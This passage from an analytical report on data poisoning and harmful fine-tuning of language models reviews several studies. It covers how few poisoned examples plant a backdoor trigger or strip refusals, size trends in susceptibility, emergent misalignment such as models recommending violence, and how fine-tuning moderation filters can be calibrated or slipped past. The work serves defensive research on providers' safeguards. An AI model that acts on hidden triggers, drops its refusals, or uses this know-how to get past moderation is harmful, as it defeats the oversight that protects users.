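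They then asked the same question about fine-tuning. They tried to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger phrase, but refuse other harmful requests as usual. Each dataset combined harmless instructions, harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer, and an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each answered with a refusal. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, trained for one pass through each dataset, and reported the median of five runs.

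Whether the attack worked depended mostly on the number of training examples that contained the trigger phrase. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold barely changed the result. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them with the trigger phrase, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained it. The model behaved normally on every request with no trigger phrase and on 93% of requests with a similar but incorrect phrase.

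GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern when the researchers tuned it through OpenAI's public service, although it needed more harmful examples than Llama did. They could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models. In the German experiment, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 altered examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

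The researchers also fitted an equation to these results, with s for the success rate, n for the size of the dataset and k for the number of altered examples:

$$s = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

Setting s to 80% gives about 32 altered examples for a dataset of 1,000 and about 37 for one of 100,000. Both figures are too low, since the experiments needed at least 50. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other equations would fit the same data. The equation does capture how little dataset size matters, since a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about five more altered examples.

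The range of 50 to 90 examples applies to training in a trigger, and does not estimate how many it takes to break a model's refusals altogether. The harmless data never contains the trigger phrase, so nothing in it teaches the model to ignore the phrase. The rest of the dataset has more effect on refusals in general. It can weaken them, as Alpaca did, or reinforce them, as Zhang and colleagues found for some harmless examples. The triggered datasets also contained one refusal for every harmful answer, which presumably helped the model keep refusing when the phrase was absent. A customer's contaminated file would not normally include such refusals.

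The effect also depended on later training. When the triggered examples all came first, enough clean training afterwards almost eliminated their effect on Llama. A further round of training on 100 corrective examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of switching to German to below 30%.

The broader finding, that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share of the data, also seems to hold when there is no trigger, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Their 500 harmful examples had almost the same effect in the largest dataset (56.4%), where they made up 0.6% of the data, as in the smallest (56.2%), where they made up 9%. The effect was weaker in the conversation summaries (35.6%), where they made up 3.3%. Dilution cannot explain this difference, since that share lies between the other two, so something about the task or its data probably protected the models.

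### Should a provider limit the rate or the count?

Many studies cannot show whether the number of harmful examples or their share of the dataset matters, because they vary the share (the poisoning rate) while keeping the dataset size fixed. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), for example, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 1,000 examples and got harmful scores of 2.2%, 16.2%, 57.3% and 71.3% when 0%, 10%, 30% and 50% of them were harmful. The number of harmful examples rose with the share, from 0 to 500, so either could have caused the increase.

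Nguyen and colleagues also varied the dataset's size, using a version of Llama-2-7B they had first trained with Booster, a method meant to make safety harder to undo. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the model gave harmful answers 1.6% of the time after fine-tuning on 500 examples and 44.5% of the time after fine-tuning on 2,500. A limit on the poisoning rate would have allowed both datasets or rejected both. A dataset of 1,000 with 250 harmful examples led to 13.5% harmful answers, while one of 1,500 with 300 led to 31.8%, despite its lower poisoning rate. Fifty more harmful examples seem too few to explain the whole increase. Some of it may have come from the larger dataset's additional updates in each of the 20 passes.

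Fifty harmful examples make up 5% of a dataset of 1,000 and 0.1% of a dataset of 50,000. A provider that rejects any dataset with more than 1% harmful data would reject the smaller one and train on the larger, although the evidence suggests that the two would do similar damage. The same rule would allow up to 500 harmful examples in the larger dataset, and Yang and colleagues' models gave harmful answers about half the time after training on that many.

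A limit of 25 harmful examples would stop both files, but it would allow a file containing only ten harmful examples, which is what corrupted GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. The near-constant number comes from datasets made up mostly of harmless data, and it may not hold for files with no harmless data.

| Dataset | Limit of 1% | Limit of 25 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful out of 10 | Rejects | Allows |
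| 50 harmful out of 1,000 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 50 harmful out of 50,000 | Allows | Rejects |
| 500 harmful out of 50,000 | Allows | Rejects |

For files of substantial size, limiting the number of harmful examples works better than limiting their share of the file. A provider can cover very small files by limiting the share as well. The figure of 25 is only an illustration. The right number depends on the model and the training settings, and nobody has published it for a closed-weight model now on sale.

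A count limit is harder to apply than a rate limit because the provider sees only what its filter flags. GPT-4o, with a recall of 74%, would flag about 37 of the 50 harmful examples, but OpenAI's moderation tool, with a recall of 40%, would flag about 20, which is under the limit of 25. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless example in a thousand would also flag about 50 examples in a clean file of 50,000, so the same limit would reject that file.

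A provider could get around part of this by removing the flagged examples and limiting the number it expects to remain. If F is the number of harmful examples flagged, after subtracting the expected false positives, and r is the filter's recall, then

$$\text{harmful examples remaining} \approx F \times \frac{1 - r}{r}$$

For Yang and colleagues' 1,108 removed examples and a recall of 73.9%, this gives the 392 harmful examples that were left. For the file with 50 harmful examples, it gives about 13. A large clean file would lose some harmless examples but would no longer fail because of its size. The estimate depends on an accurate recall figure, though, and a provider that measured recall on undisguised data would underestimate how many harmful examples remain in a file whose owner had disguised them.

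## Why do some models learn harmful behaviour more easily than others?

Within a series of models, larger versions usually learn more harmful behaviour from the same data than smaller ones do. The best evidence comes from Bowen and colleagues, who tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series. However, one series showed the opposite trend, and later comparisons have given mixed results. Other differences between models can outweigh size. Yang and colleagues tuned five models on 100 harmful examples, and the largest, Llama 2 13B, was one of the two most resistant.

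### The size trend

The 24 models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and all had gone through safety training. The eight series were Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, two generations of Gemma, Qwen 1.5, Qwen 2 and Yi 1.5. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned each model for five passes on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned.

They did this with all three kinds of harmful data: answers to harmful requests, slanted political commentary, and code with a security flaw that depends on the year in the prompt. For the commentary, they had Claude 3 write about Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News personality.

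After each pass, the researchers tested the models on new prompts. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 using StrongREJECT. Scores for the other two datasets ran from −1 to 1, where 1 meant highly persuasive commentary against Biden, or good code with the flaw in it. They then subtracted each model's score before tuning to get its learned score, so that a model that was already compliant would not look susceptible.

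To measure the effect of size, they fitted a regression of the form

$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N$$

Here N is the number of parameters, α is a constant for each series s, and γ is a constant for each poisoning rate p. The series constants account for whatever the models in a series have in common, such as the developer's approach to safety training. β therefore measures how the learned score changes with size among models of the same series, given the same amount of harmful data.

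The paper writes "log" without giving a base. However, the size axis of its main graph has marks at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each mark is about 2.72 times the one before, so the base is almost certainly e, the base of the natural logarithm. For harmful questions, β was 0.063 after five passes, and the predicted gap between the smallest and the largest model is

$$0.063 \times \ln\left(\frac{72}{1.5}\right) = 0.063 \times 3.87 \approx 0.24$$

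If the base were 10, the gap would be only 0.11.

| Harmful data | β after five passes (standard error) | p-value | Predicted gap, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Political commentary | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| Code with a hidden flaw | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | 0.09 |

A gap of 0.24 is large. If every compliant answer scored 0.75, the largest model would comply with about 32 more requests in every 100 than the smallest. But given the standard error, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.40.

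The trend was statistically significant for harmful requests after every pass and for political commentary only after the fourth and fifth, but it was not significant for the flawed code. These p-values may be somewhat too low. Results from the same model at different poisoning rates are not independent, so the researchers grouped them when calculating the standard errors. According to the paper's text, they grouped results by model, but according to the table's caption, they grouped them by series. If they grouped by series, there were only eight groups, and standard errors based on so few groups tend to be too small.

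A good filter lowers the dose of harmful data, so it matters whether model size still makes a difference at low doses. Bowen and colleagues tested this by letting the effect of size vary with the poisoning rate. After one pass through the data, the effect was weaker at low rates for harmful requests and political commentary. That pattern was no longer significant for harmful requests from the second pass on, and it reversed for political commentary from the third. The pattern never appeared for flawed code. So they found no consistent sign that the size trend fades at low doses, but the lowest dose they tested was 25 harmful examples.

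### The exception

In Google's open-weight Gemma 2 series, the larger models learned less of the harmful behaviour than the smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues had not predicted this. They singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results for eight series, and chance tends to exaggerate how unusual the most extreme result looks. They corrected for this with a statistical method that pulls each series' estimate towards the average of all eight.

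Gemma 2's corrected slope for harmful requests was −0.063 after five passes, with a 96% probability that the true slope was negative. This is as steep as the overall trend but in the opposite direction. For political commentary, the slope was −0.141, with a probability above 99.9% that it was truly negative. For the flawed code, it was −0.011, and the probability was only 64%, which is weak evidence of a negative slope. A second correction method led to much the same conclusions.

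The researchers suggest that distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, may be responsible. They also note that the trend may be due more to fragile small models than to robust large ones, since the 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. Both could be true if distillation made the small version fragile. That possibility is worth checking in closed models, because many of those on sale, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, are the smaller members of their families. If the larger versions turn out to be unusually robust instead, other developers might be able to copy whatever protected them.

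Without Gemma 2, the size trend was significant for all three datasets after every pass, except after the first pass on the flawed code, where it was borderline. But leaving out the one series that doesn't fit is a poor way to establish a general rule. Another developer's next series might behave like Gemma 2, and eight series are too few to estimate how often that would happen.

### Do other comparisons agree?

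*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings. They kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

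Under this protocol, the differences between developers' models almost disappeared. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence all averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 on StrongREJECT across the malicious attacks.

Hossain and colleagues also tested two larger models. After training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. The larger models scored higher, as Bowen and colleagues' regression would predict, but the gaps were 0.05 and 0.10 rather than the predicted 0.09 and 0.14, roughly. Under a different type of attack, however, the two Qwen models scored almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.89. Hossain and colleagues concluded that the larger models were about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones.

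These results are compatible with the size trend because the two studies measured different parts of the dose-response curve. Bowen and colleagues fixed the training settings and used small amounts of harmful data diluted with harmless text. Hossain and colleagues looked for the most damage an attacker with full control of the model could do. Yang and colleagues' models also differed greatly after 100 harmful examples but much less after 1,500. Models that can be made equally harmful can still differ in how much harmful data that takes, and a provider needs to know this amount if its filter lets a few dozen harmful examples through.

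Other studies examine emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow flawed task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. A model trained to write insecure code may start recommending violence. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this in GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models of up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 sentences, such as one about what the model would do to someone who betrayed its trust. Another model graded the completions from 0 to 10, and the difference between the two copies' scores measured the effect of the insecure code.

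Only two of the open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of their runs. Three others did so in one run, and seven never did. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 (p = 0.012), so size accounted for a little under half of the variation. The correlation depends heavily on a few very large models and on an outside estimate that GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study of models between 1 and 32 billion parameters, where larger models tended to be less misaligned, though the result was not statistically significant. They suspect that the effect of size has a threshold above 200 billion parameters, which would make small models a poor guide to large ones.

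Models fine-tuned on harmless data show no clear ranking by size either. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports harmfulness scores of 0.300 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.204 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.224 for Qwen2.5-32B after one pass through Dolly, the set of ordinary instructions that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. The smallest model did worst, and the difference between the two Qwen models is within the margin of error.

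The evidence for the size trend with harmful data comes from few studies. In an overview of how safety problems change with scale, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists only one trend under poisoning and harmful fine-tuning, the finding for models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It describes the other work under that heading as showing that safety training is fragile, but gives no trend by size for it.

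### Are newer models more susceptible?

The size trend in Bowen and colleagues' regression is not evidence that new models are more susceptible than the ones they replace, even though new models are often larger and more capable. The models in a series usually come out at about the same time, and the regression's series constants remove any difference between an older series and a newer one. Trends within Llama 2 and within Llama 3 therefore do not show whether Llama 3 is more susceptible than Llama 2.

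*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the most recent comparison, instead found that the two newest of its eight open-weight models, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible to emergent misalignment. Release date did not consistently predict how the other six ranked. The two newest models are also larger than Qwen3-8B, Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B, three of the others tested, so susceptibility did not simply rise with size either. However, a model can look robust simply because it learned little of anything during tuning, and the researchers suspect that their method, which trains a small set of added parameters, had little effect on one of the models.

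Capability is hard to separate from size, because the larger models in a series are generally also more capable. Comparing models of the same size but different ability would help. *TamperBench* comes close to this with its Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. These models ended up almost equally harmful, but the attacks were strong enough that they could have hidden differences that would appear at low doses of harmful data. The next section covers a comparison of two Gemini generations, which gives more direct evidence about the effect of release date.

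A more capable model can do more harm once corrupted, whether or not it is easier to corrupt. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, describes tests in which researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models of different sizes. The dangerous capabilities of the resulting models increased with size. Two models could therefore lose their refusals after the same number of harmful examples and still pose very different risks.

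### What could explain the size trend?

Larger models may learn more from each example, a property called sample efficiency. Bowen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that larger language models need less data to reach a given level of performance. If this explanation is right, a large model picks up harmful behaviour quickly for the same reason that it quickly picks up a customer's report format.

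*Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a paper from outside safety research, offers some evidence that training data affects larger models more strongly. It describes experiments that inserted special material into the initial training of small language models, with between 179 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The effects generally grew with size. For instance, including test questions in the training data had a stronger effect on the larger models.

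Souly and colleagues, however, needed as many altered documents to plant a trigger in large models as in small ones. If larger models learn more from each example, they should have needed fewer documents, unless the extra clean text they trained on cancelled out the advantage. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the triggers were simple and produced low-stakes behaviour, so the result may not apply to refusals.

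Alternatively, safety training may be easier to remove from larger models. Their refusals could depend on a smaller part of what they have learned, so that less training would undo them. Schreiber and Goldstein's results fit this idea to some extent. Models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60 between the starting level and the change, and this held after the researchers controlled for size. DeepSeek-V3.1 also deteriorated about twice as much as its base version, which lacks the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Size cannot explain that difference, because both versions have the same number of parameters. But it may only mean that a well-behaved model has more room to deteriorate, as the researchers acknowledge when they note that such models could be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

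Data that a model has no reason to refuse can help separate the two explanations. If larger models just learn faster, they should also learn faster from this data. If instead their safety training is easier to remove, the trend should appear mainly with data they would normally refuse. The trend for political commentary was significant, which supports faster learning, but only weakly, because developers often train their models to be even-handed about politicians. The flawed code is a better test because the model has to learn a new habit, but the trend there was significant only when Bowen and colleagues left out Gemma 2.

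A more decisive experiment would teach small and large models from the same series two things, using the same number of examples: to answer harmful requests, and to follow a harmless new convention, such as ending every answer with a summary in French. If the larger models learned both faster by a similar factor, weaker safety training would not be needed to explain the result. If they learned only the harmful behaviour faster, weaker safety training would be the likelier cause. Researchers could then repeat the training on harmful requests with base models that have had no safety training. If the trend comes from removing refusals, it should disappear in those models.

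Part of the trend may also come from the way researchers measure harm. A model's StrongREJECT score rises when it refuses less often or when its answers become more specific and convincing. Suppose a small and a large model both refuse 40% of harmful requests after tuning, and that their other answers average 0.5 and 0.75 for quality. They would score 0.30 and 0.45, although they were equally willing to help. In *TamperBench*, the versions of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to follow instructions usually scored higher after tampering than the base versions but refused about as often, so the difference seems to have come from better answers. The instruction-trained Qwen3 models scored lower than their base models, partly because they refused more and partly because their answers were worse.

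Better harmful answers are dangerous, but a provider would want to know whether a higher combined score comes from weaker safeguards or a more capable model. Publishing refusal rates alongside the combined scores would show how much each contributes.

Model size may be a stand-in for something else. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. A model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. Some of what determines the outcome is therefore present before the model sees any harmful data. The predictions were for individual questions, and it is not yet known whether a similar measurement could rank whole models by susceptibility.

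### How far does this apply to closed models?

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders cannot place those models on Bowen and colleagues' line. The line also stops at 72 billion parameters. Extending it to a model ten times larger would add 0.15 to the predicted score for harmful requests, but the score cannot exceed 1, so the increase must level off at some point. Schreiber and Goldstein's possible threshold also suggests that new effects may appear in very large models.

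Bowen and colleagues' tests of GPT models do not settle the question. OpenAI blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o models, so only GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had scores on harmful requests. After fine-tuning on the flawed code, GPT-4o mini learned more of the hidden behaviour than GPT-4o did. If GPT-4o mini is the smaller model, as its name implies, this result is the opposite of the trend for larger models to learn more harmful behaviour.

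The training procedure may matter too. To save memory, Bowen and colleagues worked with compressed copies of the open-weight models and trained only a small set of added parameters. They doubt that training all the parameters would change the result much, but they did not test this. A provider may use a different procedure, and customers may choose different settings.

The general danger seen in open-weight models also applies to closed ones. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on insecure code in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, just as some of the largest open-weight models did. A provider cannot infer the size of the effect in its own closed model from open-weight results, but it can measure it by fine-tuning that model on increasing amounts of harmful data, with the settings it offers to customers.

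## Should moderation be stricter for more susceptible models?

Moderation should probably be stricter for more susceptible models, at least for data screening. A provider that wants two models to be equally safe after tuning has to let less harmful data through to the one that learns harmful behaviour faster. The provider also has to consider how much damage each model could do once corrupted, which can justify strict checks even on a model that resists harmful data well. Some models may be so susceptible that no setting of the existing filter would protect them.

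### The Gemini comparison

The proposal comes from Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, a FAR.AI study of deliberate attacks on fine-tuning APIs. They suggest that closed models may need "moderation APIs with sensitivity calibrated to susceptibility" until someone works out how to build safeguards that survive determined tampering. They don't say how a provider would calibrate the sensitivity.

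Their evidence is that Gemini 1.5 Flash's harmfulness score was about 50 percentage points higher after training on wholly harmful data than after training on data with a low poisoning rate. The difference was only 10 to 20 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already near the maximum at the low rate. A filter that cut the harmful share from 100% to that low rate would therefore have prevented much of the damage to 1.5 Flash but very little of the damage to 2.0 Flash. To protect 2.0 Flash, the filter would have to remove far more harmful data. The comparison doesn't show how much more, because it has no results for 2.0 Flash at lower rates.

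The size of the gap is a poor measure of susceptibility, because a model that resisted both datasets would also show a small gap. The evidence that 2.0 Flash is susceptible is its high score at the low rate. Unlike the wholly harmful data, the low-rate data included harmless examples, which may have protected 1.5 Flash to some extent. Murphy and colleagues' simpler explanation is that 1.5 Flash learns the behaviour more slowly, so additional harmful data still makes a difference.

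Gemini 2.0 Flash is the newer model, and Murphy and colleagues report that more recent models seemed more vulnerable in several cases. One pair of models cannot establish a general trend, and the two newest of the eight models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* were the least susceptible. But the pair does show that a provider cannot assume a limit that worked for one generation will work for the next.

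Models' scores were also often closer together after the strongest attacks than after training on plain harmful answers. If that holds generally, differences in susceptibility matter less against a skilled attacker than for a customer whose data is carelessly prepared or contaminated. Matching moderation's strictness to susceptibility would then mainly protect such customers.

### From a tolerated score to a required recall

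To apply the proposal, a provider would first choose the highest harmfulness score it will accept in a tuned model, such as 0.1. It would then use the model's dose-response curve to find the largest poisoning rate that keeps the score at or below that level. Finally, it would work out how good its filter must be to bring a customer's data down to that rate.

Let q be the share of harmful examples in the submitted data, r the filter's recall and f its false-positive rate. The filter misses a share 1 − r of the harmful examples and leaves a share 1 − f of the harmless ones. If the provider deletes everything the filter flags, the poisoning rate of the remaining data is

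$$\text{remaining rate} = \frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r) + (1-q)(1-f)}$$

Setting this equal to the tolerable rate t and solving for r gives the recall the provider needs:

$$r = 1 - \frac{t\,(1-q)(1-f)}{q\,(1-t)}$$

The following figures are illustrative and assume a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Harmful share of submitted data | Recall needed if the model tolerates 2% | Recall needed if the model tolerates 0.2% |
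|---|---|---|
| 1% | No filter needed | 80% |
| 10% | 82% | 98% |
| 50% | 98% | 99.8% |

When 10% of the data is harmful, a filter can miss 18 of every 100 harmful examples for the more resistant model but only two for the more susceptible one. GPT-4o, the best filter in Yang and colleagues' comparison, had a recall of 74%. That would leave a poisoning rate of about 2.8%, which is too high for either model.

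A tolerance of 0.2% is not extremely strict. It allows ten harmful examples in a file of 5,000, and Murphy and colleagues found that as few as ten could almost entirely remove a model's refusals.

The false-positive rate has little effect on this calculation. If it rose from 1% to 10%, the recall needed for a 2% tolerance would rise only from 82% to 83.5%. Customers would notice the increase much more, because they would lose a tenth of their harmless data.

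The harmful share of a submitted file matters a great deal, but the provider doesn't know it in advance, and a malicious customer can choose it. If every example in a file is harmful, every example the filter misses is harmful too, so deleting flagged examples can't lower the harmful share unless recall is 100%. The provider therefore also needs a rule for rejecting entire files.

There is a further problem with setting the tolerance as a rate, since the number of harmful examples usually matters more than their share. In a file of 5,000 with 500 harmful examples, a recall of 82% leaves about 91 of them. In a file of 50,000 with 5,000 harmful examples, the same recall leaves about 910, although the remaining rate is still 2%. If the provider instead decides that the model can tolerate k harmful examples, and the customer submits H, the required recall is

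$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{H}$$

A filter would need a recall of 98% to leave no more than 91 of the 5,000. Moderating the larger file for the resistant model therefore requires about as good a filter as moderating the smaller file for the susceptible one.

### Rejecting whole files

The phrase "too many examples" in OpenAI's error message suggests that OpenAI counts flagged examples and rejects a file with too many. Bowen and colleagues made 24 attempts to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on poisoned data, and OpenAI's data screen blocked only one. They guess that OpenAI avoids a stricter threshold because it would reject too many harmless files.

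A worked example shows why that guess is plausible. Take a file of 5,000 examples and a filter with a recall of 74% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If the file is clean, the filter will flag about 50 examples by mistake. If each mistake is independent of the others, the standard deviation of that number is

$$\sqrt{5000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 7$$

With 100 harmful examples in the file, the filter would flag 74 of them and 49 harmless ones, 123 in total. That is about ten standard deviations above the average for a clean file, so almost any sensible limit on flags would separate the two files. With ten harmful examples, the total would be about 57, only one standard deviation above the average. Many clean files would produce that many flags by chance.

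The next table shows what happens as the provider lowers the limit or improves the filter. The rows are illustrative, and in each one the provider would reject nearly all files with 100 harmful examples.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Reject at this many flags | Clean files rejected | Files with 10 harmful examples rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 1% | 70 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 74% | 1% | 58 | 14% | 48% |
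| 95% | 1% | 70 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 74% | 0.1% | 12 | 0.5% | 62% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 12 | 0.5% | 91% |

The filter in the top row may be good enough for a model that can tolerate 50 or so harmful examples, but it is nearly useless for a model that ten can corrupt. Lowering the limit from 70 to 58 catches about half of the files with ten harmful examples, but it also rejects one clean file in seven. A very susceptible model therefore needs a better classifier as well as a lower limit.

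In the table, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% helps most, raising the share of bad files caught from 5% to 62%. Raising only recall, from 74% to 95%, barely changes the share caught, because it adds just two correct flags to 50 false ones. For deleting examples, by contrast, recall was almost all that mattered. A provider that both deletes flagged examples and rejects suspicious files therefore needs to improve recall and the false-positive rate.

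Harmful examples are harder to detect in large files. A clean file of 50,000 examples would produce about 500 false flags with a standard deviation of 22, so the provider would have to raise the limit to about 560 to keep rejecting only 0.4% of clean files. It would then catch about 72% of files with 100 harmful examples, compared with practically all such files at the smaller size, even though the damage would be similar.

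Real filters will do worse than these figures suggest, because their mistakes are not independent. The examples in a customer's file usually share a subject and style, so if a filter mistakes one message about self-harm from a crisis charity for harmful content, it will probably do the same with many others. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, another thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of 900 examples. If those 17 were harmless, a file of 5,000 with the same false-positive rate would produce about 94 flags, above the limit of 70.

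If the false-positive rate averages 1% but varies between customers with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the standard deviation of the number of flags in a clean file rises from 7 to about 26. A limit of 70 flags would then reject about a fifth of clean files. Missed examples also come in groups, because a filter that fails to recognise one kind of harmful example may miss every example of that kind in the file, whatever its average recall.

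Accepting more false positives also doesn't always catch many more harmful jobs. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), a language model investigated entire fine-tuning jobs and rated their risk from 0 to 10. With a full set of investigative tools, it detected 6.2% of the harmful jobs at a false positive rate of 0%, 56.2% at 1%, and 60.1% at 5%. A provider that moved from 1% to 5% for a susceptible model would reject five times as many harmless jobs to catch about four percentage points more of the harmful ones. These percentages are rough, because the false positive rate comes from 100 audits of only five harmless tuned models, so 1% is a single wrong verdict. But like the table, they illustrate that past some point a provider can only improve moderation by using a better detector.

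### Measuring the curve

All of this assumes the provider has a single dose-response curve for each model. In practice a model has many, because the damage depends on the kind of harmful data, the harmless data around it and the training settings.

In Bowen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o developed a strong political bias but did not learn the hidden coding flaw, which GPT-4o mini partly learned. A provider that tested only for the coding flaw would have considered GPT-4o the safer model and might have set a lenient limit for political content too.

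Other kinds of data take effect only when they make up a much larger share of the fine-tuning data. *CANARY* (2026), a paper on detecting contaminated fine-tuning data, describes a model trained on varying amounts of harmful medical advice. Even with a technique for amplifying the signal, the model gave harmful answers only when at least 7.5% of the data was harmful. It gave 4 harmful answers out of 30 at 7.5%, and 8 out of 30 at 20%. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models complied with harmful requests about half the time when answers to such requests made up just 0.6% of the data.

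However, a provider should not conclude that fine-tuning data with 7% harmful medical advice is safe, because a test with 30 questions can miss a modest amount of harm. A model that gives harmful answers 9% of the time still has about a 6% chance of giving 30 harmless ones.

The harmless part of the data also affects how harmful a model becomes, and the effect differs between models. Murphy and colleagues combined the same harmful data with two different harmless datasets. One dataset generally left GPT-4o mini more harmful than the other did, while the reverse was generally true for GPT-4o and the two Gemini Flash models. The differences varied greatly with the kind of harmful data. A ranking of models by susceptibility may therefore depend on the harmless data that customers use.

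Murphy and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with four poisoning rates from 0.2% to 2%, at five learning rates, and tested the models after each of five passes through the data. Harmfulness tended to rise with the poisoning rate, the learning rate and the number of passes. All the harmful datasets did limited damage with the mildest combinations of settings and close to the maximum with the most aggressive. A provider that lets customers choose their settings would therefore have to set its limit for the riskiest settings it offers, or vary the limit with the settings each customer picks.

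Measurement error limits how precisely a provider can match moderation to a model's susceptibility. Murphy and colleagues scored each model on 60 harmful requests, and Bowen and colleagues used 50. Suppose a model refuses 52 of 60 requests and its other eight answers each score 0.75. Its harmfulness score is 0.10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.16. A provider that tolerates scores up to 0.1 could not tell from such a test whether the model is within that limit. Scores also vary between repeated training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that fine-tuning itself makes safety test results less consistent.

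Still, a provider could afford the measurements. Murphy and colleagues paid an average of $50 for each job on a closed model, and each job took 1.5 to 4 hours. Testing six doses of three kinds of harmful data, with five repeats of each, would take 90 jobs, or $4,500 per model at customers' prices for one set of training settings. Outside researchers have smaller budgets. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, each tuned copy of GPT-4o mini cost $17.42 with the Alpaca dataset and $37.95 with Dolly, and the researchers compared multiple copies only for Alpaca.

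When each model has several curves, the cautious choice is to set the limit by the steepest one. A provider whose classifier distinguishes kinds of harm could instead set a separate limit for each kind, so that a few slanted articles count less than a few sets of instructions for violence.

### Susceptibility or severity?

Susceptibility leaves out what a person could do with the model once its safeguards are gone. A rough way to combine the two is

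$$\text{expected damage} = S \times h(d)$$

where d is the dose of harmful data that gets through, h(d) is the harmfulness score at that dose and S is the damage that a fully compliant version of the model could do.

Suppose two models receive the same dose. The less capable one is very susceptible and reaches a score of 0.6, and its S is 1. The more capable one resists well and reaches only 0.1, but its S is 20. The expected damage is 0.6 for the first model and 2.0 for the second, so the provider should be stricter with the second, even though it is harder to corrupt. To keep expected damage below 0.5 for each model, the provider must keep the less capable model's score below 0.5 and the more capable model's score below 0.025.

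This changes the first step of the calibration procedure. The provider should set the tolerated score according to what the model can do, and only then use the dose-response curve. The size trend suggests that susceptibility and capability often rise together, and when they do, both are reasons for stricter checks on the same models. They conflict for a small model that is easy to corrupt, or for a large one that is as robust as Gemma 2's larger versions seemed to be.

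Severity is harder to measure than susceptibility. StrongREJECT grades whether an answer is specific and convincing but not whether it is correct, so a model that confidently gives useless instructions can still score highly. Murphy and colleagues point out that their strongest attacks brought essentially every model they tested close to the top of the scale. At that point the score no longer distinguishes between models, and the main question is how capable each one is of causing harm. They explain that this is hard to answer because researchers cannot try out harmful plans in the real world, and a public test that covered sophisticated and extreme harms in enough detail could serve as a manual.

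Their main recommendation to companies does not depend on calibration. They say that before offering a model for fine-tuning, a company should test what the model could do if its safeguards failed completely, and make a formal case that it still could not cause severe harm. This seems the right approach for the most dangerous capabilities. If even one corrupted copy would be intolerable, the provider should not rely only on a filter, however strict, and would do better to restrict who can tune the model or not offer tuning. Calibration is more useful for lesser harms, where a provider can accept that bad data will occasionally get through.

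### One standard for every model

The obvious alternative is to apply the strictest rule to every model. A provider would then not need susceptibility curves, and would not risk moderating a model too lightly because it underestimated the model's susceptibility. Customers would also have no reason to pick a model for its weaker checks.

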